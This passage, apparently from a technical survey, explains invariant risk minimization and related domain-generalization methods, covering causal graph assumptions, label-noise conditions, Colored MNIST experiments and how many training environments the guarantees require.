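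**The sample is selected.** Suppose F causes Y, but the data contain every example with label 1 and only a third of those with label 0. In this sample, the probability of label 1 rises from 0.75 to 0.9 when F = 1, and from 0.25 to 0.5 when F = 0. Selection has changed the relation between cause and label, although the label's equation is the same. Selection that depends only on the label preserves the distribution of F given the label, so it has the same consequences as a change in label frequencies. Selection that depends only on F preserves the distribution of the label given F, and selection that depends on both F and the label can change both conditional distributions.

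The cow photographs are a mixed case because photographers favour certain combinations of animal and background. The distribution of shape given the animal stays the same across environments if shape and background are otherwise unrelated. The distribution of the animal given its shape also stays the same, because shape fully determines the label.

For the same reason, Peters and colleagues allow researchers to split one dataset into environments only on a variable that the label does not influence, directly or indirectly. If the label is whether a person earned a degree, distance to a college qualifies because it precedes the degree. Splitting on an effect of the label would select on the label and could destroy the invariance that the method tests for.

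### Which method fits which graph

Domain-invariance methods enforce different, often contradictory conditions, and none consistently beats ordinary training on realistic benchmarks. In *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, Wang and Veitch (2022) attribute these contradictions to the causal graph. Their main example is a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Its performance varied across 11 Thai clinics, possibly because of factors such as room lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops.

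Wang and Veitch define a spurious factor as something that affects the input and is statistically related to the label without causing it. Lighting would be one if staff more often left the lights on for patients with poor sight. The invariant part of the input is whatever would have been the same under different values of the spurious factors, such as the number of damaged vessels. They assume that a hidden common cause links the spurious factors to the label, and that only the distribution of this common cause changes between environments. They prove that these assumptions leave three families of graphs:

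- **Anti-causal:** the label causes the features, as in the retina example. The invariant part has a fixed distribution given the label, so the suitable methods match the distribution of Φ(X) across environments separately for each label.
- **Confounded outcome:** the features cause the label, but the hidden common cause also affects the label directly. An example is predicting whether readers find a product review helpful, when cheerfulness influences both the text and the readers' verdict. The suitable methods match the overall distribution of Φ(X).
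- **Confounded descendant:** the input contains both causes and effects of the label, and the hidden common cause reaches the label only through its causes. Predicting a disease from a large set of medical tests can be like this. The suitable methods keep the distribution of the label given Φ(X) fixed, and IRM enforces a weaker version of this condition.

Using the wrong condition can make a representation depend more on the spurious factors, and it can do harm even when there are none. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, label 1 makes up half of one environment and 90% of another, and a method forces Φ(X) to have the same overall distribution in both. A classifier that predicts label 1 half the time in the first environment must then do so in the second, where it can be right at most 60% of the time. They give the limit as 20%, which appears to be a mistake. If a feature causes the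 label and the feature's frequency changes between environments, as in the first graph above, matching the distribution of Φ(X) within each label rejects that causal feature.

The right condition is necessary but not sufficient for a representation to ignore the spurious factors. A representation that uses a spurious factor may also satisfy the condition if that factor's relation to the label happened to stay the same in training.

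IRM also needs an adjustment in the anti-causal family, because no single classifier is optimal in every environment when label frequencies change. Wang and Veitch restore a common optimum by weighting each example by P₀(Y)/Pₑ(Y), where P₀ is a reference set of label frequencies and Pₑ the frequencies in environment e. Researchers who use IRM often balance the labels this way without reporting it. Wang and Veitch point out that the weighting changes which graph the method assumes.

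Even the matching condition does not always produce a robust predictor. In the confounded-descendant family, the best predictor built on the invariant part is the same in every environment. In the anti-causal family, its risk grows only with the shift in label frequencies, so if no label becomes more than twice as common as in training, the risk at most doubles. The confounded-outcome family has no general guarantee, because the hidden common cause can change the relation between features and label arbitrarily unless a further assumption limits how that cause and the features combine.

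Wang and Veitch consider most benchmark tasks anti-causal. They use this to explain why matching within labels consistently did better than matching overall in an earlier comparison. The explanation came after the results, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

Data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the inputs, depends less on the graph. In all three families, it learns the best predictor that ignores the spurious factors if the alterations cover every value of those factors and change nothing else, and the model must give all copies of an input the same representation. The difficulty is knowing which alterations are safe. Changing the brightness of a retinal photograph doesn't affect the diagnosis, but changing a bird's colour may make it look like a different species.

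### Fixing the feature's mean given the label

IRM requires the average label given the feature to be the same in every environment. Huh and Baidya, in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022), propose the reciprocal condition, that the average feature given the label be the same. This average is E[f(X) | Y], where f(X) is the predictor's output. Their practical version, MRI-v1, requires only that the average of f(X)·Y be the same in all training environments.

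In the two-bit model of the previous section, the average product for the predictor w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ is w₁a + w₂bₑ. It can be equal in two environments with different values of bₑ only if w₂ = 0, which removes colour from the predictor. This condition is linear in the weights, so it avoids the extra solutions that the squared terms created for IRMv1. At 10% label noise, the best remaining predictor is 0.8X₁, which exact IRM also selects.

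Huh and Baidya prove that, for linear predictors in general, MRI-v1 gives every spurious feature a weight of zero if there are more training environments than spurious features and the environments differ in enough directions. MRI-v1 also does better than IRMv1 in their image experiments, but they have no proof for nonlinear predictors.

The reciprocal condition suits the graph in which the label causes its features. Huh and Baidya allow features to cause the label instead only if label frequencies are the same in every environment. The causal feature's distribution must also stay fixed, because a shift would change the feature's mean given the label. MRI-v1 is more sensitive than the full condition to label frequencies, which can change the average product even when that mean stays fixed.

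### Invariant features that are not causes

In the anti-causal family, the useful features are effects of the label, so an invariant feature need not be causal. Invariant and causal features can also differ when the input contains a true cause of the label.

In another version of the three-variable model, the noise variance of Y is 10 in every environment, and only the distribution of the cause X₁ changes. The effect X₂ always equals Y plus noise with variance 1. The best prediction from both variables is X₁/11 + 10X₂/11 in every environment, with a squared error of 0.91, while predicting from X₁ alone gives an error of 10. Invariant causal prediction accepts both {X₁} and {X₁, X₂}, and their intersection correctly identifies X₁ as the only cause. IRM selects the invariant predictor with the lowest training risk, which uses X₂.

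Whether that choice is a mistake depends on the unseen environments. If none of them changes the equation for X₂, the predictor that uses both variables is best, and using only the cause discards useful information. If one of them sets X₂ to one million, only the causal predictor still predicts well. Arjovsky notes that when E_all excludes some of the interventions that leave the label's equation unchanged, the causal predictor can be one of many invariant predictors.

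Hidden common causes are more dangerous when they bias a slope that stays the same across the training environments. Let F = H + N as before, with both variances equal to 1, and add a second, independent cause W, so that Y = F + H + W. The training environments change only the distribution of W. A regression on F and W gives F a slope of 1.5 in every training environment, though its causal effect is 1. If F had no effect on Y, the slope would be 0.5 and just as stable. No test on these environments can reveal the problem, because none of them disturbs F. The slope would change in a new environment that sets F independently of H.

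IRM would use the confounded slope because it is invariant and lowers the training risk. Invariant causal prediction would return only W, because the subset {W} also passes, with F and H together acting as noise. This result omits F, which is a real cause, but includes no false causes. Peters and colleagues prove that even when hidden common causes violate the method's assumptions, the variables it identifies from unlimited data are direct or indirect causes of the label, provided that no influences cancel exactly.

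### When the graph's variables are latent

Invariant causal prediction works only if the observed variables are themselves the nodes of the causal graph. Suppose a sensor records A = X₁ + X₂ and B = X₁ − X₂ instead of the cause X₁ and the effect X₂. No subset of {A, B} isolates X₁, because A and B each mix cause and effect, and together they determine both. The combination (A + B)/2 equals X₁, but the method searches only over subsets of the observed variables. The problem is worse with images, because no subset of pixels corresponds to the shape of a cow.

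The search must therefore cover functions of the input, of which there are infinitely many, so IRM replaces the list of subsets with a representation Φ. In the linear theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues, the label is Y = Z₁·γ + ε, where the noise ε has mean zero and is independent of the latent features Z₁. The input is an unknown linear mixture of Z₁ and other features Z₂, which may be related to Z₁ and to the noise in any way. If some linear function of the input recovers Z₁, and the training environments are numerous and varied enough, then a predictor that is invariant across the training environments is also invariant across unseen ones.

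This theorem does not assume a causal graph. Z₁ may be a cause of the label, but the theorem requires only that the two have a stable linear relation. The result therefore applies more widely, but it concerns invariant features, which are not necessarily causal.

Arjovsky also proves a result for a small nonlinear case with a specific graph. A discrete latent cause determines a binary label, apart from random flips. The label determines a binary effect, apart from random flips whose probability depends on the environment. The input is an unknown invertible function of the cause and the effect, much as an image of a coloured digit combines shape and colour. For almost every pair of flip probabilities, two training environments are enough to guarantee that a representation ignores the effect if the average label at each of its values is the same in both environments. The result requires the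 random flips of the label, because without them the cause would fully determine the label, and a representation that kept both cause and effect would also be invariant.

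## Assumptions about label noise

Label noise is the part of the label that the invariant features don't determine. Some of it comes from annotators' mistakes. Qiao and Low (2024) point out in *Understanding Domain Generalization* that it also arises when an input lacks some of the information needed to determine the label. Arjovsky's nonlinear result holds only if random flips affect the label. Other results hold only if those flips are independent of colour, or are equally common in every environment.

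### Three separate assumptions

In regression, the noise is a random amount ε added to the label. In classification, it is a random flip from one label to another. Theorems make up to three assumptions about it:

- Independence from the invariant features: an animal's shape says nothing about how large the noise is, or whether someone has mislabelled the picture.
- Independence from the spurious features: the background says nothing about it either.
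- Sameness across environments: the noise has the same distribution everywhere.

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues use one model for regression and another for classification. Their regression model requires the noise to be independent of the invariant features and to have zero mean and bounded variance. The noise may be related to the spurious features, and its distribution may change between environments. In their classification model, a hyperplane in the space of invariant features separates the two classes, and noise then flips the label with probability q, which is below one half and the same in every environment. The flip is independent of the invariant and spurious features taken together.

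If the noise depends on the invariant features, a regression can learn the wrong slope. The hidden common cause in the previous section raised the slope on F from 1 to 1.5 in this way. In classification, some dependence is harmless. Suppose annotators mislabel untidy digits more often than neat ones, but the error rate for each shape is the same in every environment. The average label for each shape is then still invariant, and the best classifier stays the same if annotators label each shape correctly more than half the time. If they put 60% of the untidy fives in the wrong class, the classifier that best fits their labels will put all of the untidy fives in that class.

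### Additive noise and flipped labels

When ε averages zero and is independent of the invariant features, the average label given those features does not depend on the variance of ε. In the three-variable model, for example, changing that variance altered only the size of the causal predictor's error. Kamath and colleagues accept such changes in the loss as long as the same invariant predictor is best in every environment.

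A changing noise variance can still affect which predictor has the lowest worst-case risk. Suppose Y = X₁ + ε and there are only two possible environments. In the quiet one, ε and X₂ both have variance 1, and X₂ is unrelated to everything else. In the noisy one, ε has variance 100 and X₂ equals ε. The causal predictor X₁ has mean squared errors of 1 and 100, while X₁ + 0.9X₂ has errors of 1.81 and 1. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) excludes such cases with two assumptions. The variance of the label given the invariant features must be the same in every environment, and in at least one environment the rest of the input must provide no further information about the label. The invariant predictor's error then equals that variance in every environment, and no predictor can have a lower error in an environment where the rest of the input is uninformative.

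In regression, the noise level can change while the average label for a given value of the causal feature stays the same. This is impossible with two-valued labels, because their average fixes their whole distribution. Suppose the label and the causal feature S both take the values 1 and −1, and the label differs from S with probability α. The average label when S = 1 is then 1 − 2α, so it changes whenever the flip rate does. Treating the flip as an added amount does not help, because that amount is either 0 or −2S and its average, −2αS, depends on S. For this reason, as Kamath and colleagues note, the linear theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues does not cover sign flips.

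Suppose the causal feature disagrees with the label more often in one training environment than in the other, while colour is equally unreliable in both:

| | First environment | Second environment |
|---|---|---|
| Causal feature disagrees with the label | 10% | 30% |
| Average label when the causal feature is 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Colour disagrees with the label | 20% | 20% |
| Average label when colour is 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

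Colour passes the invariance test but the causal feature fails it, even though the best decision rule based on the causal feature is the same in both environments (predict 1 when the feature is 1, and −1 otherwise). If the errors in shape and colour are independent given the label, as in the two-bit model, colour is the only informative feature that satisfies the exact IRM constraint under squared loss. In an unseen environment where colour disagrees with the label 80% of the time, the resulting classifier is right 20% of the time. A classifier based on the causal feature would be right between 70% and 90% of the time if the flip rate stayed in its training range. Adding a training environment with a different colour error rate would make colour fail the test too, but IRM could then only produce a constant prediction.

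A loss that only counts errors would accept the causal feature here, because the best rule has not changed. But it would also accept colour, as it does in the original Colored MNIST. The test on averages can reject colour in that dataset only because it is sensitive to changes in confidence, and this sensitivity also makes it reject the causal feature when flip rates differ.

For binary labels, the usual invariance assumption means that the flip rate for each value of the causal feature is the same in every environment. *Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2023) also makes this assumption. An environment with more careless annotators violates it, even if nothing else differs.

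*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng et al., 2025) distinguishes a change in confidence from a change in the best classifier. It studies tasks such as judging whether a sentence is offensive, where annotators can disagree about the same text. It compares the best single classifier for the pooled data with the best one that also receives information about the environment. The difference between their error rates is at most the probability that they predict different labels, and at least that probability with each disagreement weighted by a margin, the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely labels.

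Suppose a classifier sees only the causal feature, and labels are flipped 10% of the time in one environment and 30% in another. Knowing the environment would not help, because the same rule is best in both. If the second rate were 60%, the best rule there would be the reverse. With environments of equal size, the best classifier that ignores the environment would then be wrong 35% of the time, and the best one that uses it 25%. This ten-point difference equals the lower bound, since the two classifiers disagree in half the cases and the margin in those cases is 0.2. An invariance test on averages rejects the causal feature for both pairs of flip rates, although the best classifier differs between environments only for the second pair.

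### Fully and partially informative features

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues define invariant features as fully informative if, in every environment, the label is independent of the input given those features. This condition is written Y ⊥ X | Φ*(X), where Φ* extracts the invariant features. The features are partially informative if the condition fails in at least one environment, so that the rest of the input provides further information about the label there.

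Features can be fully informative without determining the label. With a flip rate of 25%, they predict the label correctly only 75% of the time, but they are fully informative if nothing else in the input indicates which labels were flipped. Whether this is so depends on how the spurious feature arises. In both columns below, the label differs from the shape 25% of the time, but colour is a copy of the noisy label in one and of the clean shape in the other, with a 10% error rate in each case.

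| | Colour copies the noisy label | Colour copies the clean shape |
|---|---|---|
| Label is 1 when shape and colour both indicate 1 | 96% | 75% |
| Label is 1 when shape indicates 1 and colour indicates 0 | 25% | 75% |
| Colour agrees with the label | 90% | 70% |

If colour is generated from the noisy label, it also carries the label's errors. When colour and shape disagree, the most likely explanation is that a flip changed the label, so the best predictor follows colour. If colour is instead generated from the clean shape, it carries no information about the flips. It still predicts the label when used alone, and it is still spurious if its error rate changes between environments, but it adds no information about the label once the shape is known.

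In the left-hand column, even unlimited data would not stop ordinary training from using colour, because colour lowers the training loss. In the right-hand column, the predictor with the lowest squared or logarithmic loss uses only shape, provided all combinations of shape and colour occur. The invariance constraint then adds little. The label depends on shape and colour in the same way in every environment, so a representation that keeps both satisfies the constraint. The theorems for the two cases also require assumptions about support, which a later section covers.

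Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues argue that most datasets labelled by people have fully informative invariant features, because people ignore a digit's colour when they label it. They make an exception for pictures so blurred that the annotator guesses from the background. In that case the background influences the label directly, and the shape is only partially informative.

### Two versions of Colored MNIST

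The original Colored MNIST is the anti-causal version. Arjovsky and colleagues chose the colours from the noisy labels, so shape is only partially informative.

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues built a covariate-shift version, in which the distribution of the images changes between environments but the distribution of the label given the whole image does not. They leave the labels clean and pick each image's colour at random. In the first training environment, they then keep an image with probability 0.9 if its colour matches its label and 0.1 if it does not. These probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 in the second training environment, and 0.1 and 0.9 in the test environment. Colour therefore matches the label in 90%, 80% and 10% of the images, as in the original. Unlike in the original, the digit determines the label, so a classifier could in principle be right every time.

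The 2020 and 2021 papers both tested the two methods on both versions. The 2020 figures are for 60,000 examples.

| Test accuracy | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal, 2020 | 28.0% | 67.2% |
| Anti-causal, 2021 | 16.8% | 67.0% |
| Covariate-shift, 2020 | 91.9% | 90.4% |
| Covariate-shift, 2021 | 60.3% | 61.5% |

In both papers, IRM is far ahead on the anti-causal version, and the methods are nearly equal on the covariate-shift version. In the 2020 experiments, IRM needed a lot of data to gain this advantage. With 5,000 examples, both methods were right about a quarter of the time on the anti-causal version. The range of penalty weights probably helped IRM too. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues chose the weight using only the training environments, a procedure that gave Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz about 10% accuracy. But Ahuja, Wang and colleagues tried only four values, all 10,000 or more, which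 excluded the weak penalties that favour colour.

The papers differ on how well the two methods do on the covariate-shift version. The 2021 paper describes the earlier result as a failure of both methods, which is inconsistent with their test errors of 8% and 10%. The amount of training may explain part of the gap. In the 2020 paper, ordinary training ran for about 118,000 steps, and its accuracy rose from 53% with 1,000 examples to 92% with 60,000. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues note that, in a simplified version of the problem, gradient descent eventually finds the classifier that ignores colour, but very slowly. The data-generating process does not prevent ordinary training from succeeding here, so results depend on the model and how long it trains.

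A spurious feature can also carry information about the noise alone. In a further variant, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues let colour depend on whether the label was flipped, instead of on the label itself. Colour alone then doesn't help predict the label, but a classifier that also uses shape can tell from the colour whether to reverse the answer the shape suggests. This dependence changes at test, where IRM was right 55% of the time, not much better than guessing, and ERM 32%.

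### When noise makes ordinary training prefer the spurious feature

Even label flips that are independent of everything else can push ordinary training towards a spurious feature if data are limited. Qiao and Low analyse a linear classifier with many more inputs than training examples. A few inputs are invariant, a few are spurious, and thousands are irrelevant. The invariant inputs separate the classes perfectly before noise flips each label with probability η. The spurious inputs indicate the correct class for a share γ of the examples.

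The classifier can fit every training label, including the wrong ones, by using the irrelevant inputs to memorise the exceptions. An invariant classifier has to memorise the flipped labels. A spurious classifier has to memorise every example whose given label differs from what the spurious inputs indicate. With 1,000 examples and γ = 0.99, the expected numbers are:

| Flip rate | Memorised by the invariant classifier | Memorised by the spurious classifier | Difference |
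|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 25% | 250 | 255 | 5 |
| 40% | 400 | 402 | 2 |

In general, the difference is n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η), where n is the number of examples. Gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Qiao and Low assume that the invariant inputs need weights at least as large as the spurious ones, because real invariant features are usually harder to learn. They prove that, with high probability, the spurious classifier has the smaller total norm if

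‖w_inv‖² − ‖w_spu‖² ≥ n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η)C

Here w_inv and w_spu are the weights that the two classifiers place on the invariant and spurious inputs, and C is the average penalty for memorising one example. A stronger spurious correlation and more noise both make the condition easier to meet, while more data make it harder. The theorem compares a classifier that relies on the invariant inputs with one that relies on the spurious inputs, but a trained classifier can rely on both. In simulations with 1,000 examples and 3,000 irrelevant inputs, the classifier that used all inputs moved closer to the spurious classifier as noise increased. Its accuracy on examples that broke the spurious correlation was almost perfect with clean labels and fell steadily as more labels were flipped, though it fell less with more data.

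IRMv1 resists this kind of memorisation. For a single example with label 1, ordinary training keeps raising the predicted probability towards 1. Qiao and Low show that the penalty multiplies this update by a factor that turns negative once the probability passes a threshold, which their formula puts barely above one half when λ = 100. The calculation treats one example as a whole environment, whereas the real penalty averages over many examples and lets errors cancel. Even so, in experiments on coloured digits with added label noise, IRM and V-REx, a method that penalises differences in loss between environments, clearly outperformed ordinary training at high noise levels. After 20,000 training steps with 25% noise, they had memorised few of the wrong labels, while ordinary training had memorised many.

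The advantage did not extend to photographs. The task in Waterbirds is to classify the type of bird, which usually matches the background, and the task in CelebA is to classify whether a person is blond, which few of the men are. Qiao and Low measured accuracy in the worst group, such as waterbirds on land, before and after flipping 10% of the training labels. In the versions marked with a plus sign, the learner is given only two environments, which have different shares of the rare groups. In the other versions, each group is its own environment.

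| Worst-group accuracy, 0% → 10% noise | ERM | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.7 → 61.4 | 87.0 → 58.8 | 87.4 → 59.2 |
| Waterbirds+ | 81.5 → 64.6 | 78.5 → 63.3 | 78.3 → 66.6 |
| CelebA | 88.1 → 63.1 | 88.0 → 59.3 | 89.3 → 60.2 |
| CelebA+ | 71.7 → 65.4 | 75.4 → 62.4 | 73.9 → 69.9 |

With noise, IRM did worse than ordinary training (ERM) on all four, and V-REx did better on two. Qiao and Low suggest several reasons. Pretrained networks need fewer training steps and so memorise less. The spurious feature may not be the easier one to learn, since gender could be harder to recognise than blond hair. The strength of the spurious correlation also differs by less than two percentage points between environments in the plus versions, compared with ten in Colored MNIST. *A Language Anchor-Guided Method for Robust Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025) likewise reports that methods that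 partly resist label noise generally do no better than ERM.

Label noise also undermines a common remedy for spurious correlations, which is to train a preliminary model and give more weight to the examples it gets wrong. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, point out that mislabelled examples have high losses too. In the setting above, with 1,000 examples, γ = 0.99 and 10% noise, a model that used only the spurious feature would get about 108 examples wrong, of which about 99 would be mislabelled and only 9 would be correctly labelled exceptions to the spurious correlation.

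Label errors do more damage when they fall mainly on examples where the spurious feature is misleading, which violates the assumption that noise is independent of the spurious features. Suppose shape always indicates the true class, colour does so 80% of the time, and annotators mislabel 12% of all examples. If the errors are spread evenly, shape agrees with the given label 88% of the time and colour 73%. If they all fall where colour is misleading, shape still agrees 88% of the time, but colour now agrees 92%. Jo and colleagues found that a label-correction method based on similar examples works well when noise is evenly spread but degrades substantially when it is concentrated like this.

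Their own method measures how much the training data must change to match a small reference set, and gives less weight to examples that increase this amount. They report that it remains robust under both kinds of noise. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also learns weights for the examples, and it gave almost all mislabelled examples from rare groups a weight near zero. Its worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when up to 40% of the labels in the held-out set were corrupted. Both methods depend on a separate set of examples with reliable labels and known groups, which supplies information that the noisy training data lack.

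## How many training environments are needed, and how different they must be

Splitting one dataset at random into ten parts gives ten environments with the same distribution, so comparing them reveals nothing about which features are causal. A guarantee therefore needs conditions on both how many environments there are and how they differ. For linear models in which the input mixes the latent features, the known guarantees require more environments as the number of dimensions grows. In some other settings, two are enough. The number needed depends mainly on how many rival predictors the environments have to rule out.

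### The linear theorem for IRM

Arjovsky and colleagues prove their theorem for the linear model described earlier, in which Y = Z₁·γ + ε and the d-dimensional input X is an unknown linear mixture of Z₁ and Z₂. The representation Φ is a matrix of rank r, so it keeps r independent combinations of the inputs and discards the remaining d − r directions.

Take a candidate predictor built on Φ, and let x be the difference between its weights on the inputs and those of the true invariant predictor. For each environment e, define the vector

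gₑ = E[XXᵀ]x − E[Xε]

Each entry of gₑ is the average product of one input and the candidate's prediction error. If the candidate is the best linear predictor on top of Φ in environment e, the average product of its error and any combination of inputs that Φ keeps must be zero. So gₑ must lie in the span of the d − r directions that Φ discards.

A candidate that is invariant across the training environments meets this condition in all of them, so all the vectors gₑ must lie in a space of d − r dimensions. Linear general position is the assumption that this never happens when the candidate is wrong. Formally, the training environments lie in linear general position of degree r if there are more than d − r + d/r of them and, for every non-zero x, the vectors gₑ span more than d − r dimensions. Under this assumption, x must be zero. Any predictor that is built on a representation of rank r and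 is invariant across the training environments is then the true invariant predictor, so it is invariant across all environments.

The formula for the number of environments comes from counting. A wrong candidate has d numbers to adjust, the entries of x. With m environments, the first d − r vectors can define the space, and each of the other m − d + r vectors must then satisfy r equations to lie in it. The equations outnumber the adjustable numbers when r(m − d + r) is greater than d, which is the same as m > d − r + d/r. For an input with 10 dimensions, this gives:

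| Rank of the representation | Number of environments must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 |
| 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 13 |
| 1 | 19 |

A representation of higher rank needs fewer environments because the prediction error in each one must be uncorrelated with more combinations of the inputs. At rank 1, each environment contributes a single equation, the zero-gradient condition that IRMv1 approximates. With three inputs and squared loss, the solutions for one environment form the surface of an ellipsoid. A second environment usually reduces them to the curve where two such surfaces meet, and a third to isolated points. The theorem's requirement at rank 1 is stricter. It forbids the vectors gₑ from all lying in any space of d − 1 dimensions, although only the space perpendicular to the candidate's weights matters.

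Arjovsky and colleagues also prove that, with enough environments, matrices E[XXᵀ] drawn at random from a continuous distribution satisfy general position with probability one. But real environments may differ in only one respect, as in the two-bit model, where only the reliability of colour changes. At 10% label noise, the extra solutions described earlier have a zero gradient at every level of colour reliability. Their vectors gₑ therefore all lie on one line, and even a thousand such environments would not be in general position of degree 1. The theorem does not cover sign flips, but the example shows why many environments may not be enough if they differ in only one respect.

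Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, object that the theorem does not determine the rank of the representation IRM finds. They also consider the requirement extreme for high-dimensional inputs. For a 784-pixel image generated from ten latent features, a representation of rank 10 would need more than 852 environments. In a linear model even that would not be enough, because general position would require the vectors gₑ to span at least 775 dimensions. Ten latent features can change the image in only ten directions, so the vectors span at most ten. One would first have to reduce the input to those ten directions.

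For other problems, IRM needs fewer environments than the theorem requires. Arjovsky and colleagues simulated data with 10 causal and 10 non-causal input dimensions. They used three environments, although the theorem would require more than 12 at rank 10. IRM still estimated the weights more accurately than ordinary training in every version of the experiment, usually by orders of magnitude. The theorem's condition must rule out every wrong candidate of a given rank, whereas IRM works if the right candidate scores better than the wrong ones. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic and leave open which problems need only a few environments.

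### A threshold for Gaussian features

Rosenfeld and colleagues give a sharper answer for classification. In their model, the label Y is 1 or −1 with fixed probabilities, and the latent features are

Z₁ = Y·μ + Gaussian noise with variance σ²

Z₂ = Y·μₑ + Gaussian noise with variance σₑ²

The mean μ and variance σ² are the same in every environment, while μₑ and σₑ² may differ between environments. The input is a linear function of Z₁ and Z₂, and both can be recovered from it. The learner has unlimited data from each training environment. Let k be the number of dimensions of Z₂.

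Let k be the number of spurious dimensions. The theorem shows that with more than k training environments, and under certain non-degeneracy conditions, no linear representation that satisfies the IRM constraint with a non-zero classifier uses Z₂, so IRM recovers the invariant predictor. With k environments or fewer, if their means μₑ are linearly independent, some representation satisfies the constraint while using Z₂. The resulting predictor has strictly lower training loss and error rate than the best predictor based on Z₁ alone, so IRM does not recover the invariant predictor.

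With three invariant and six spurious dimensions, for example, the threshold is seven environments. Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem would require ten for a representation of rank 3, and it doesn't cover cases with fewer environments.

### Two environments, then a third

The failure below the threshold can occur with two spurious features, A and B. Suppose both have variance 1 and the two labels are equally common. In one training environment, the spurious mean μₑ is (1, 0), so A helps predict the label and B does not. In the other, μₑ is (0, 1), so only B helps, and neither feature has a stable relation to the label across the two environments.

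The combination W = (A + B)/√2 satisfies the IRM constraint. Projecting either environment's mean onto the direction (1, 1)/√2 gives 0.707, so W has mean 0.707·Y and variance 1 in both environments. In a Gaussian model with equally common labels, the log-odds of label 1 given a feature are the feature's value multiplied by 2 × mean/variance, where the mean is the feature's mean for label 1. The best weight on W is therefore 1.41 in both environments, as the constraint requires.

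We now add one invariant feature with mean 0.5·Y and variance 1. The table gives the accuracy of three predictors in the two training environments they were fitted to and in two others.

| Predictor uses | Training environments | Mean (−1, 0.5) | Mean (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature only | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| W only | 76% | 36% | 8% |
| Both | 81% | 50% | 19% |

IRM selects the predictor that uses both, because it has the lowest training loss. Ordinary logistic regression on the pooled data finds the same predictor without the invariance constraint, since A and B play identical roles once the two environments are combined. When the spurious mean is (−1, −1), its projection is −1.41, so the relation between W and the label reverses and the predictor is wrong four times out of five.

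If the environment with mean (−1, 0.5) is added to the training data, W no longer qualifies, because its mean there is −0.354·Y and its best weight is −0.71. No other combination of A and B can replace it. A direction has the same projection onto (1, 0) and (0, 1) only if its two components are equal, (c, c). Its projection onto (−1, 0.5) is then −c/2, which equals c only if c is zero. Mixing in the invariant feature does not help, because it adds the same amount in all three environments. Three environments therefore suffice for two spurious dimensions if the environments' means do not lie on one line.

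The general proof similarly uses a direction in which the projected mean is proportional to the variance in every training environment, because the best weight is then the same everywhere. Each environment contributes one equation, and the equations always have a solution when there are at most k environments with linearly independent means. The representation can also keep any direction in which all the training means are zero, since such a direction appears uninformative in training and gets no weight. With m environments, the representation can keep k + 1 − m spurious dimensions in total. For example, if there are k = 6 spurious dimensions, it can keep five of them with two environments and one with six.

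If the variances differ between environments, k + 1 environments are generally too few for k spurious dimensions. Suppose there is one invariant feature, Z₁, with mean Y and variance 1, and one spurious feature, Z₂. The spurious feature has mean Y and variance 1 in the first environment, and mean 2Y and variance 3 in the second. The combination 2.414·Z₁ + Z₂ then has mean 3.414·Y and variance 6.828 in the first environment, and mean 4.414·Y and variance 8.828 in the second. Its best weight is 1 in both, and it predicts better than Z₁ alone, even though there are more environments than spurious dimensions. The non-degeneracy conditions exclude this case, but they can never hold with exactly k + 1 environments. Ruling out every such combination generally takes k + 2.

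### A predictor that uses only spurious features

The table also shows that W alone beats the invariant feature in training, by 76% to 69%. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever there are k environments or fewer with linearly independent means. Some predictor then satisfies the IRM constraint using only spurious features. If the labels are not too unbalanced, it has a lower error rate than the invariant predictor in every environment where its feature separates the labels better, as measured by the ratio of mean to standard deviation. With so few environments, the IRM solution may therefore be far from the invariant predictor.

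Adding environments weakens the purely spurious predictor before eliminating it. If the spurious means of m training environments have length 1 and are mutually perpendicular, the best shared combination of spurious features has a projected mean of 1/√m. In the example, this combination beats the invariant feature with up to three environments and ties with it at four. In simulations, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that the purely spurious predictor kept its advantage until the number of environments was roughly the number of spurious dimensions minus the number of invariant ones.

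They also tested the threshold by training IRM on data with three invariant and six spurious dimensions. The invariant features alone allowed 71.9% accuracy, while the spurious ones allowed 99.8% as long as their relation to the label did not change. The test environments reversed that relation. With up to six training environments, IRM usually failed as badly as ordinary training. With seven or more, it came close to the invariant predictor.

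In a few runs, IRM succeeded with exactly six environments, possibly because the rival solution had shrunk to a single point that the optimiser could miss. Training was unstable, and IRM often collapsed to the ordinary solution without careful tuning of the penalty and learning rate. All of this applies to linear mixtures. Counting dimensions no longer gives a guarantee for nonlinear mixtures, which a later section covers.

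### Two environments with finitely many inputs

W passed the test because A and B are continuous, so one can adjust the weights in a combination until the two environments agree. This adjustment isn't possible if the input can take only finitely many values, because a representation can then only choose which inputs to merge, and there are finitely many ways to do that.

Kamath and colleagues show when two environments are enough. They describe each environment by a parameter θ, made up of one or more numbers, and assume that the probability of every combination of input and label is an analytic function of θ, meaning that near any point it equals a convergent power series. An analytic function on a connected region is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. It therefore cannot stay constant over a range of θ and then begin to change.

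If these two assumptions hold and θ ranges over a connected open set, almost any two training environments are enough for exact IRM. Every representation that is invariant across those two environments is invariant across the whole family.

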